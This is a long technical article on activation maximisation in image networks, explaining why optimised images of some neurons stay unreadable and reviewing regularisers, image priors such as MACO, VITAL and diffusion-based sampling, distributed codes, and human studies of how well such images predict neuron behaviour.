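# Neurons whose optimised images stay unreadable: why regularised activation maximisation fails for some units, and what can explain them instead

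## What an unreadable neuron is

Activation maximisation searches for the input, usually an image, that makes one chosen neuron in a trained neural network respond as strongly as possible. People then look at the image for a clue to what the neuron detects. Some of these optimised images plainly show a dog's face or a wheel. Others show a jumble of parts or nothing recognisable, even when the search includes rules that keep the picture smooth and natural. "Unreadable neuron" is shorthand for a neuron whose optimised image people cannot interpret.

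An image network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. UBC's *Lecture Notes, Week 12* describe a neuron as a feature extractor, because the weighted sum measures how similar the input is to the pattern of weights. In the first layer the inputs are pixels, so one can display the weights as a small picture. Deeper in the network the inputs are the activations of other neurons, and displaying the weights no longer produces a recognisable picture.

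Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch. A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights, known as a filter, at different positions. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses a near-copy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid of neurons. All 169 neurons in a channel detect the same pattern in different places, so researchers usually study the channel as a unit. Here, "neuron" means the whole channel unless a single position matters.

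Dumitru Erhan and co-authors proposed activation maximisation in 2009. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page, writes the idea as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(\theta, x)$$

where *h* is the neuron's activation, *θ* stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed, and *x* is the image. The condition ‖*x*‖ = *ρ* fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so the search cannot win simply by turning up the contrast. For a channel, the quantity to maximise is the sum of the activations at all positions. The search typically starts from random noise. It computes, for every pixel, which change would raise the activation, shifts all the pixels a little that way, and repeats.

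An alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most, called its dataset examples. These are easy to look at because they are real pictures, but they don't show which part of the picture mattered. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes a channel whose top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, so the channel might respond to the dog, the ball or the pair. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation helps here because it separates what causes the activation from what only accompanies the cause.

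A short list of top images can also miss some of what a channel responds to. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose nine strongest training images showed dog faces and no flowers. When they put a flowered blanket in front of a webcam, the channel responded to the flowers too, and its optimised images partly showed flowers. However, optimised images are synthetic, and the network may never receive anything like them in use.

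### The observation of 2015

Early optimised images were mostly noise. Yosinski and colleagues made them much better by combining four regularisers, operations that shrink extreme pixel values, blur the image, and blank out pixels that are faint or contribute little. For the output neurons, which stand for the 1,000 classes in the training data, they reported that a set of optimised images was nearly always enough to guess the class. In the fourth and fifth convolutional layers they found detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces, and they also mention wheels. The network learned to detect faces and text although neither was a class, presumably because they help to tell other things apart.

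They then cautioned that "not all features correspond to natural parts", which they said raised the possibility of "a different decomposition of the world" from the one people might expect. They made this remark in passing and did not count the exceptions. They hand-picked the images in their main figure of hidden layers to show how varied and interpretable such images can be, though a supplement has one image for every convolutional channel. They also left open whether the network's representations were local to single channels or spread over several.

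Molnar goes further, writing that many optimised images are not interpretable at all and contain abstract features "for which we have no words or mental concept". He also cites a result from Network Dissection, a method that compares the regions where a channel is most active with regions that people have labelled. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, another image classifier, 193 of 512 channels matched none of the somewhat over 1,000 concepts on the list, even though a match required only an overlap score above 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A longer list might include labels that fit some of these channels. The result also comes from real photographs, so it doesn't directly show whether the channels' optimised images are readable.

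### Three separate claims

Molnar's remark moves from "people cannot interpret this image" to "the image contains a feature we have no concept for". That may be right for a given neuron, but it is a further step, and people often take it without noticing. There are three claims to keep apart:

- The image is unreadable. This is about one picture and the people who look at it.
- The neuron has no short description. This is about the neuron's responses to all inputs: no phrase of reasonable length would let a person predict what activates it.
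- The neuron has no function. This is about the rest of the network: without the neuron, the output would be just as good.

A neuron with an unreadable image may still have a short description, because the image depends on the search as well as on the neuron. Yosinski and colleagues varied the strength of each regulariser for the same neurons and found that too much of one made the optimisation fail, while too much of others made the images harder to interpret. Even with fixed settings, repeated runs differ. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity, targeting a region known to respond to faces. The run with the highest predicted activity did not produce the cleanest face, so keeping only the top-scoring image would have given a worse picture of the same preference.

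Nor does a puzzling pattern of responses mean that the neuron is useless. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation: they fixed a neuron's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network became. They compared the damage with the neuron's class selectivity,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

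where *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and *μ*<sub>−max</sub> its average over all the other classes. A neuron that is active only for cats scores 1, and one that is equally active for every class scores 0. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was negative, at −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, summarise the result for a general audience: "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

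"Confusing" in that work means low class selectivity, but a neuron with low selectivity can still have a readable image. A fur detector would be active for dozens of animal classes and so score low, yet a picture of fur is easy to recognise. The ablation method also calls for caution. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews studies that disagree about how much selective neurons matter, and suggests that their reliance on deleting single neurons could explain the conflict. In one of them, deleting a class-selective neuron lowered accuracy on particular classes and raised it on others, often leaving total accuracy unchanged. The 2018 result is good evidence that hard-to-interpret neurons are not useless, but weaker evidence that they matter exactly as much as the others.

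### Readable and faithful

An optimised image is readable if people agree on what it shows. An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts how the neuron behaves on new inputs. An image can have either property without the other, so a clear image may not explain the neuron correctly.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a neuron in a middle layer of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), a 2014-era classifier, whose optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimised for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes. The dataset examples included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The neuron responds mostly to fur texture, so someone who reasonably interpreted the first image as "dog heads" would have wrongly predicted the neuron's response to the spoon.

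Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied the output neurons of Inception-V1, where the correct answer, the class each neuron should detect, is known. They compared the activations that optimised images and photographs produce in earlier layers. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a class's optimised image were about as different from those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. They also proved that a function's highest and lowest points do not, in general, determine its values elsewhere, so for any neuron there could be another with the same two extreme images and quite different behaviour in between. Optimised images therefore can't guarantee correct predictions of a neuron's behaviour, but whether such predictions usually fail in practice has to be tested in experiments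 with people.

The opposite also happens, when people can use an explanation but cannot put it into words. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants an optimised image, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps of where the feature was active. Some participants then had to click where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, and others had to describe it. Some features were easy to locate but hard to describe, and others the reverse. Confidence was a poor guide, since DINOv2 drew the most confident descriptions of the six models but came last both for locating features and for agreement between describers. The study covers directions extracted by a second network, a sparse autoencoder, and participants always had the photographs as well, so it does not measure how well optimised images of neurons work alone.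 The split between locating and describing also appears only at the level of individual features, because the two abilities were closely correlated when averaged over whole models.

One way to check whether an explanation is faithful is to test its predictions. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) starts from a guessed concept, creates new images from it and measures whether the neuron's activation changes as the guess implies. This test requires a concept that someone can state, and an unreadable image doesn't provide one.

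### One neuron or many

The individual neuron may be the wrong thing to explain. Suppose a network has to tell cats from cars, and one of its layers has only two neurons, A and B, whose activations can be positive or negative.

| | A, local code | B, local code | A, distributed code | B, distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cat | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Picture of a car | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

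The local code gives each concept its own neuron, while the distributed code represents each concept as a pattern over both neurons. In the distributed code, A outputs 3 for both pictures, so you can't distinguish them from A alone. But A + B is 6 for the cat and 0 for the car, and A − B is 0 for the cat and 6 for the car, so any later layer that can add and subtract can recover both concepts.

If one plots A along one axis and B along the other, every picture becomes a point in the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as A + B. A single neuron is also a direction, with all its weight on one axis. A layer with hundreds of channels has hundreds of axes, and the arithmetic does not require the network's concepts to line up with them.

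In the distributed code, cat parts and car parts both raise A's activation, so activation maximisation can add both, and the likely result is a jumble. A is a simple example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated concepts. Cat parts raise B's activation and car parts lower it, so the search is pushed towards cats. B's image could therefore be quite readable even though the network's code for "cat" uses both neurons, which means a readable image doesn't prove that the code is local. The example doesn't require superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, because it has two concepts and two neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this arrangement, in which features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with neurons, among the ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

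An unreadable image then has four candidate causes, and more than one can apply to the same neuron:

- The search failed or was over-constrained: as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, optimisation without constraints can produce uninterpretable patterns, while hand-designed regularisers may introduce a bias of their own.
- The maximum misrepresents the neuron, because the one input that drives it hardest looks unlike the inputs that activate it in ordinary use.
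- The neuron detects a coherent pattern that has no everyday name, such as the switch from fine to coarse detail across a boundary that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes.
- The code is spread over many neurons, and the concept lies along a direction that no single neuron's image can show.

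## How the image is made and what regularisers change

Some optimised images are unreadable because of the search that produced them. Most possible images look like noise, and any regulariser that steers the search away from noise also steers it away from some patterns the neuron responds to.

### The objective and the update step

Regularised activation maximisation looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

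where *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation for the image *x*, and *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. Nobody can try every image. An input to the network that Yosinski and colleagues used has 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 154,587 numbers. The search therefore follows the gradient, a list that gives, for every one of those numbers, how fast the activation rises when that number rises.

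In practice Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation *r* that turns an image into a slightly more regular version of itself, such as a blur. One step of the search is then

$$x \leftarrow r\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

where *η* is the step size. The step first changes the image so that the activation rises, and then tidies up the result. An operation is more flexible than a penalty, because it can do things that don't correspond to the slope of any penalty, for example setting faint pixels to zero.

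The search isn't guaranteed to find the highest activation. Activation in a deep network has many peaks as a function of the pixels, and following the gradient leads at best to a nearby one. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its images and reports that the search still hadn't converged, since the results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially.

### Why the bare search gives noise

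Without a regulariser, the search usually produces noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show this in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* for the "bell pepper" output neuron of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The final image activates the neuron strongly, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained static. This neuron clearly has a short description, so the image is unreadable because of the search method.

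The static consists mainly of high frequencies, meaning brightness that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. (Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image.) One reason is that many networks use strided convolutions, which move a filter several pixels at a time, and pooling, which summarises a block of positions in one number. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, so that it covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6. Pixels 2 and 4 each fall under two filter positions, while pixels 1, 3 and 5 fall under one. When the gradient travels back to the image, pixels 2 and 4 receive contributions from two outputs and their neighbours from only one, so the gradient alternates between strong and weak even where a smooth change would do. In two dimensions the result is a checkerboard. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the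 explanation, but adds that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network's weights also contribute to the excess fine detail in optimised images. Photographs contain much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, and the activations of the first layer's filters reflect this. Across four separately trained networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer neuron that uses both kinds of filter may need larger weights on the high-frequency ones to make up for their weak signals. The gradient passes back to the image through the same weights, and the larger ones amplify its high-frequency part. The search then adds more fine detail than the neuron would ever receive from a photograph.

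They offer this as a hypothesis, supported by the filter averages but without measurements of the second-layer weights. They also think something similar may happen in higher layers, where rare features could appear too often in the optimised image relative to common ones. If so, a hidden neuron's image could be crowded with features that seldom activate it in ordinary use.

### What each regulariser takes out

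**L2 decay** multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. Pixel values here are differences from the average training image, so decay pulls the whole image towards that average, including the parts that activate the neuron. When Yosinski and colleagues made the decay too strong, the optimisation failed.

**Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which suppresses high-frequency noise. **Total variation**, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, has much the same effect. *Feature Visualization* points out that both also suppress edges, because edges contain high frequencies too. A bilateral filter, which blurs but preserves edges, reduces the problem slightly. If a neuron detects mesh or fine fur, smoothing suppresses the pattern the image is meant to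 show.

Even after decay and blur, an image has some pattern almost everywhere, because nearly every pixel can raise the activation a little. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to keep the main object and leave the rest blank, so they tried two kinds of **pixel clipping**. One sets the faintest pixels to zero, which also deletes any faint region that matters. The other deletes the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would require running the network once per pixel, so they estimated it by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient. This estimate assumes that the activation responds linearly to each pixel, independently of the others, so it can miss pixels that matter only in combination. Strong clipping of either kind made the images harder to interpret.

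**Jitter, rotation and scaling** shift, turn and resize the image at random before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the neuron once the image has moved, so over many steps the search favours patterns that still activate it after these changes. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, size changes of up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees and then a second shift of up to 8 pixels. By the same logic, the method would also weaken a genuine pattern if the neuron needed it at an exact position or spacing.

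**Fourier preconditioning** describes the image as a sum of waves and searches over their strengths instead of pixel values. It scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images, which makes low frequencies change more at each step. It also removes the correlation between colours. Preconditioning adds no penalty, so the peaks of the objective stay where they were, but the search may take a different route and end at a different peak. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The search never converged, so a slower one might eventually have reached the same place, but preconditioning reduced high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off.

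Most of these methods act on small neighbourhoods of pixels. Nguyen and colleagues note that the images therefore match only the local statistics of photographs, and that a picture for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper. The picture can't show whether the network has learned only the shiny green skin or the search over pixels added more skin because that is much easier than assembling a whole pepper. Starting from an average of real images, or concentrating the changes near the centre, helped somewhat.

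**Generator networks** are the strongest regularisers in this group. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method in which a second network *G* turns a code *h* of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search changes the code and never touches the pixels directly:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

A small change to the code alters many pixels together, so whole objects with natural colours appear. The search can only find images that the generator can make, so it misses anything else that activates the neuron. The first version also produced images that were rather alike and resembled the nine photographs that activated the neuron most. A later version learned which codes are realistic and added noise at every step, which made the images more varied.

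### The 300 combinations of 2015

Researchers have to choose the strength of each regulariser. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of strengths for their four regularisers, looked at the images and kept four combinations that complemented one another.

| Setting | Decay per step | Blur width | Faintest pixels set to zero | Least contributing pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
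| 1 | 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | none | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0, every 4 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | 0 | 90% |

No setting uses all four regularisers. For the "gorilla" output neuron, setting 1 produced a sparse image with a few important regions, setting 2 produced fine detail, and setting 3 produced broader shapes. The neuron was the same each time, so these differences come from the settings. Yosinski and colleagues thought that setting 3 was the best single choice, but that one often learns more from viewing the images from all four settings together.

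They used setting 3 for every hidden-layer image, including those in the supplement, so the well-known pictures from that paper rely on very light decay and a blur, without clipping. If a channel looks unreadable in the supplement, that shows only that it is unreadable under this setting. They did not report how many channels would stay unreadable under the other three.

Yosinski and colleagues hand-picked the hidden-layer examples, chose the settings by looking for recognisable images, and, for each class other than the gorilla, selected four images because they were interpretable. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate a new tool, but it means we can't tell from the figures what share of neurons the tool works for.

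### A regulariser as a guess about images

There is a neat way to describe what all these regularisers have in common. Nguyen and colleagues treat the search as a combination of two probabilities:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) comes from the network under study and measures how strongly the image *x* points to the neuron *y*. The other factor, *p*(*x*), is the image prior, an assumption about how likely each image is in the first place. If one takes logarithms, the product becomes a sum, and the penalty *R*(*x*) plays the part of −log *p*(*x*). The corresponding update is

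$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial x} + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \text{noise}$$

The first term moves the image towards stronger activation, the second moves it towards more probable images, and the noise keeps the results varied. Setting *ε*<sub>2</sub> and the noise to zero gives the bare search, which is equivalent to assuming that static is as likely as a photograph. L2 decay amounts to a Gaussian prior, a separate bell curve for each pixel, centred on that pixel's value in the average image. This prior describes photographs poorly because their neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and blurring is a rough way to add that assumption.

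The correspondence is looser for hidden neurons, whose activations aren't probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues convert them to probabilities by comparing each neuron with all the others in its layer, but this changes the goal to finding an image that activates the neuron more than the others. With raw activations, an image made for "hartebeest" may activate "impala" just as strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. An operation such as clipping doesn't correspond exactly to any prior, since it doesn't follow the slope of a penalty.

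#### A linear example

A very small case shows what a prior can do to a picture. Suppose an image consists of two waves, a low-frequency one with strength *x*<sub>1</sub> and a high-frequency one with strength *x*<sub>2</sub>. The neuron simply adds them up with weights *w* = (1, 4), so a unit of fine detail counts four times as much as a unit of broad pattern. In photographs the low-frequency wave varies much more, with a variance of 100 against 1. We write these variances into a matrix Σ, with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and use the matching Gaussian prior. The objective is

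$$w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x = x_1 + 4x_2 - \frac{x_1^2}{200} - \frac{x_2^2}{2}$$

At the maximum the slope in each direction is zero, so 1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>/100 = 0 and 4 − *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0. In general,

$$x^* = \Sigma w = (100,\ 4)$$

The low-frequency wave is now 25 times as strong as the high-frequency one, although the neuron gives it only a quarter of the weight. Anyone looking at this image would conclude that the neuron detects a broad pattern. If a limit on the image's overall size replaced the prior, the optimised image would be proportional to (1, 4), which is mostly fine detail.

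The image (100, 4) correctly shows that the low-frequency wave accounts for most of the variation in the neuron's activation across photographs. That wave contributes 1² × 100 = 100 to the variance, and the high-frequency wave contributes 4² × 1 = 16. But the image is a poor guide to the weights, and hence to what happens when someone changes the fine detail of a photograph. In this example one can recover the weights, because *w* = Σ<sup>−1</sup>*x*\*. A deep network has no single *w* to recover, since the effect of each pixel depends on the rest of the image.

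The same arithmetic helps with the puzzle about preconditioning. If we write the image as *x* = Σ<sup>1/2</sup>*z*, both components of *z* have equal variance. The gradient in *z* is Σ<sup>1/2</sup>*w* = (10, 4), and following it moves the image in the direction Σ*w* = (100, 4). For a linear neuron, preconditioning without any penalty therefore moves the image in exactly the direction the Gaussian prior favours. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the match is no longer exact, but it still seems fair to count preconditioning among the image priors.

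### MACO: natural frequencies by force

The recipe from 2017 works less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied Fourier preconditioning to a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. They averaged the frequencies in ten optimised images for each of 1,000 classes and found far more high-frequency energy than in photographs. They had not seen this excess in older networks such as VGG.

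Their remedy, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi^*}\big)$$

where *r* holds the fixed magnitudes, *φ*\* the phases that the search found, and 𝓕<sup>−1</sup> turns the waves back into pixels. There is no penalty whose strength one has to tune. The method still adds random noise and random crops during the search.

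In the linear example, such a rule would fix the two waves at a ratio of 10 to 1, the ratio of their standard deviations, so neurons with weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) would get the same picture. MACO keeps the information about where things are but discards how strongly the neuron responds to each frequency. This may be worthwhile for recognising objects, but it could remove what matters for a neuron that detects a particular texture.

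Fel and colleagues scored the images in three ways: how close they were to photographs of the class inside the network, how close the distributions of the two sets were, and whether other classifiers recognised the class. Recognition by other classifiers improved most. When the images came from a ResNet, VGG16 recognised the intended class in 20% of those made with the older Fourier method and 90% of those made with MACO. For the same network, the distance between the distributions fell only from 318 to 313.

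An ablation of MACO on one transformer found that removing the transparency mask, the crops and the noise raised the average activation from 5.1 to 11.7 and made the images less plausible. The more natural images therefore activate the neurons less than half as strongly on average. This is expected if the constraints keep the search away from unnatural peaks, but it also means that the published image is far from the neuron's actual maximum.

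All three scores need a class to compare with, so they apply only to output neurons. The study with human participants also used output neurons. The evidence for hidden channels is a small set of unscored pictures from several depths of two transformers. MACO may well have made some hidden neurons readable for the first time, but Fel and colleagues did not measure this. They also caution that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network, and that showing a misleading cue the network relies on may require frequencies that photographs lack.

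### VITAL: matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to match the distribution of activations that a set of reference photographs produces in earlier layers, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. Activation maximisation often produces an image that repeats one motif all over, which gives a channel high activations at many positions. Few photographs do that, so matching their distribution discourages repetition.

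The method compares two distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has activations 9, 8, 7 and 6 at four positions of the generated image, and 0, 5, 0 and 1 in a reference photograph. Sorted from high to low, the reference values are 5, 1, 0 and 0, so the search tries to bring the 9 down to 5, the 8 down to 1 and the other two down to 0. This keeps one strong response and weakens the repeats. If there are several references, the method averages their sorted values before making the comparison.

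Sorting discards positions, so the target contains no direct information about where in the image each thing belongs. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that both VITAL and the methods they compare it with have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

Hidden neurons pose a further problem, because the photographs that activate a neuron have things in common besides the feature it detects. If most of the animals stand on grass, matching the photographs will add grass to the image. VITAL handles this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target neuron to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to it. VITAL then multiplies the activations by these estimates before matching them. In an example with a neuron that detects ears, one earlier channel was active on the ears and another on the background, and relevance propagation marked only the ears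 as relevant.

Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL produces more understandable images than earlier methods across several architectures, on a range of measures and in a user study. Their main visual comparison uses class images, for which the references are random photographs of the class, so a recognisable result is not very surprising.

For a hidden neuron, VITAL's references are the patches of training photographs that activate it most, so the prior itself includes real images of what the neuron responds to. If those patches share an obvious theme, VITAL can make a clear picture of it, but a person could have found the theme by looking at the patches. If they have nothing obvious in common, the method has to match an average of unrelated things, and there is little reason to expect a readable result. A better image from VITAL therefore doesn't show that the theme was missing from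 the dataset examples. VITAL's relevance weighting can still add information, because it may separate the part of each patch that matters to the neuron from the rest.

### The KL-minimal soft constraint

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, replaces the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Let *p*(*x*) be the distribution of natural images and *s*(*x*) the activation. The method asks for a distribution *q* in which the average activation reaches some target, and which otherwise stays as close to *p* as possible. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as *q* favours images that are rare under *p*. The constraint is soft because single images may fall short of the target as long as the average reaches it. The solution is

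$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *β* = 0 this gives ordinary natural images, and a larger *β* gives more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly.

For the linear neuron and the Gaussian prior from before, this formula makes *q* another Gaussian, centred at *β*Σ*w* = (100*β*, 4*β*) and with the same spread as the photographs. The sampled images therefore vary naturally, which a single optimum can't, but on average they lean towards low frequencies exactly as the single image did, because a better sampler doesn't remove the influence of the prior.

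Real images don't follow a Gaussian, so the method uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture through many small denoising steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished picture, computes the neuron's activation for that estimate and nudges the process towards a higher activation. The nudge approximates a correction term that exact sampling would require but that generally can't be computed.

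The main test used 100 directions found in DINOv3, a recent vision model, by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly the four images for each direction shared a theme. The human average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO, at similar activation levels. All four people scored the new method higher, but the size of the difference varied a lot. One person's averages were 3.57 and 1.02, while another's were 2.90 and 2.77.

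The most relevant test for hidden neurons is a smaller one in the same paper, which applied the new method to 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 randomly chosen directions. GPT-5.4 rated the results, and 28% of the neurons and 74% of the directions scored above 2.5. By this measure, 72 of the 100 neurons still had no clear theme, despite a strong prior trained on photographs. The test had only this one rater, and the authors describe it as a pilot. They also didn't run an older method on the same neurons, so we don't know how many of the 28 would have been unreadable with it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better image priors alone will make most neurons readable.

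The choice of prior also made a visible difference. Swapping the diffusion model for one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces lowered one automatic score of image quality from 0.58 to 0.48 but barely changed another (6.78 to 6.74). Neither score measures whether the new images suggested a different meaning. The paper warns that even a broad prior over natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

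### Too little prior or too much

*Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from search with no regulariser to choosing real photographs from a dataset. Methods closer to the photographs give more realistic images, but these are more likely to contain things that merely accompany what the neuron detects. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, Offert (2017) calls regularisation a form of "pre-interpretation", because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images before anyone has looked at the result.

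For a neuron that responds to fur texture, a weak prior may produce static with a hint of fur, which people can't interpret. A strong generator trained on images where fur appears mostly on animals may produce a whole dog. The second image is far easier to read, but the generator added the dog.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for powerful priors, but they also have evidence that the optimised images reflect more than the generator's biases. When they trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, the optimised images came out in the swapped colours. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they then erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still included one. The generator could easily have drawn a bird, so the missing birds revealed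 a real fault in the captioning network.

In both cases the researchers could check the picture, either against the known colours in the training data or by testing the caption for an edited photograph. No such check is available for a hidden neuron whose function is unknown. If its image becomes readable only under a strong prior, we can't tell from the image alone whether the recognisable object came from the neuron or from the prior.

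## How often people can read the images

An optimised image may look clear because of a strong prior, so a better test is whether it helps people predict how strongly new photographs will activate the neuron. Researchers have run such tests since 2020, and the results give a rough idea of how often optimised images help.

### The forced-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and their co-authors introduced the task that several later studies adopted. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, describe a trial that goes as follows:

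1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate a neuron strongly on the right of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the left.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One activates the neuron very strongly and the other very weakly.
3. The participant clicks on the photograph that they think activates the neuron more, and says how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 3.
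4. The screen shows the right answer, and the next trial begins.

The reference images are either optimised images or photographs, and in a control condition there are none. The two new pictures are always photographs. To do well, a participant has to see in the reference images what the neuron responds to, so the task tests whether the images are both readable and faithful.

Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time, so a score of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected accuracy is then

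$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

and an accuracy of 75% means that the participant knew the answer in half of the trials. Real participants also have hunches that are better than guesses, so this is only a rough conversion.

### Optimised images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues used Inception-V1 and made their optimised images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Their first experiment covered 45 neurons, 36 chosen at random and nine hand-picked because they seemed interpretable. Its ten participants all knew this kind of network. The second experiment covered 80 random neurons with 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and also varied the number of reference images.

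| Experiment and reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second: nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second: one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The ± values are two standard errors. Participants in the first experiment who saw no reference images scored close to 50%, so the optimised images helped. Photographs helped more, and with them people were more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. By the rough conversion above, participants in the first experiment knew the answer in 64% of the trials with optimised images and 84% of those with photographs. In the second experiment, the figures are 44% and 82%. The score for optimised images seems to depend quite a lot on which neurons and people were sampled.

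Experts did no better than laypeople. The hand-picked neurons scored only slightly higher than the random ones. This is mildly reassuring about the hand-picked images in publications, though nine neurons are too few for a firm conclusion.

One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the new pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks behave on natural images, and that an optimised image is supposed to isolate what the neuron detects. This is a fair answer for anyone choosing a method, but it doesn't explain how people succeeded with photographs. They could have matched whole scenes without knowing which part the neuron responds to.

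### Predicting what a covered patch does

A second experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), used a task in which matching whole scenes doesn't help. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron, made two copies, and covered a 90 by 90 pixel square in each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more.

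Someone who knows that a neuron detects dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible. If optimised images isolate the cause of the activation, they should help people make this choice.

The experiment had five conditions with 50 crowd workers each, and it used neurons from nine layers of Inception-V1. Accuracy with optimised images was 68 ± 4% according to the paper's abstract, and 67 ± 4% for the crowd workers according to its main text. It was 60 ± 3% with no reference images. It was between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 3% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Optimised images therefore raised accuracy by seven or eight percentage points compared with no reference images, but had no clear advantage over ordinary photographs.

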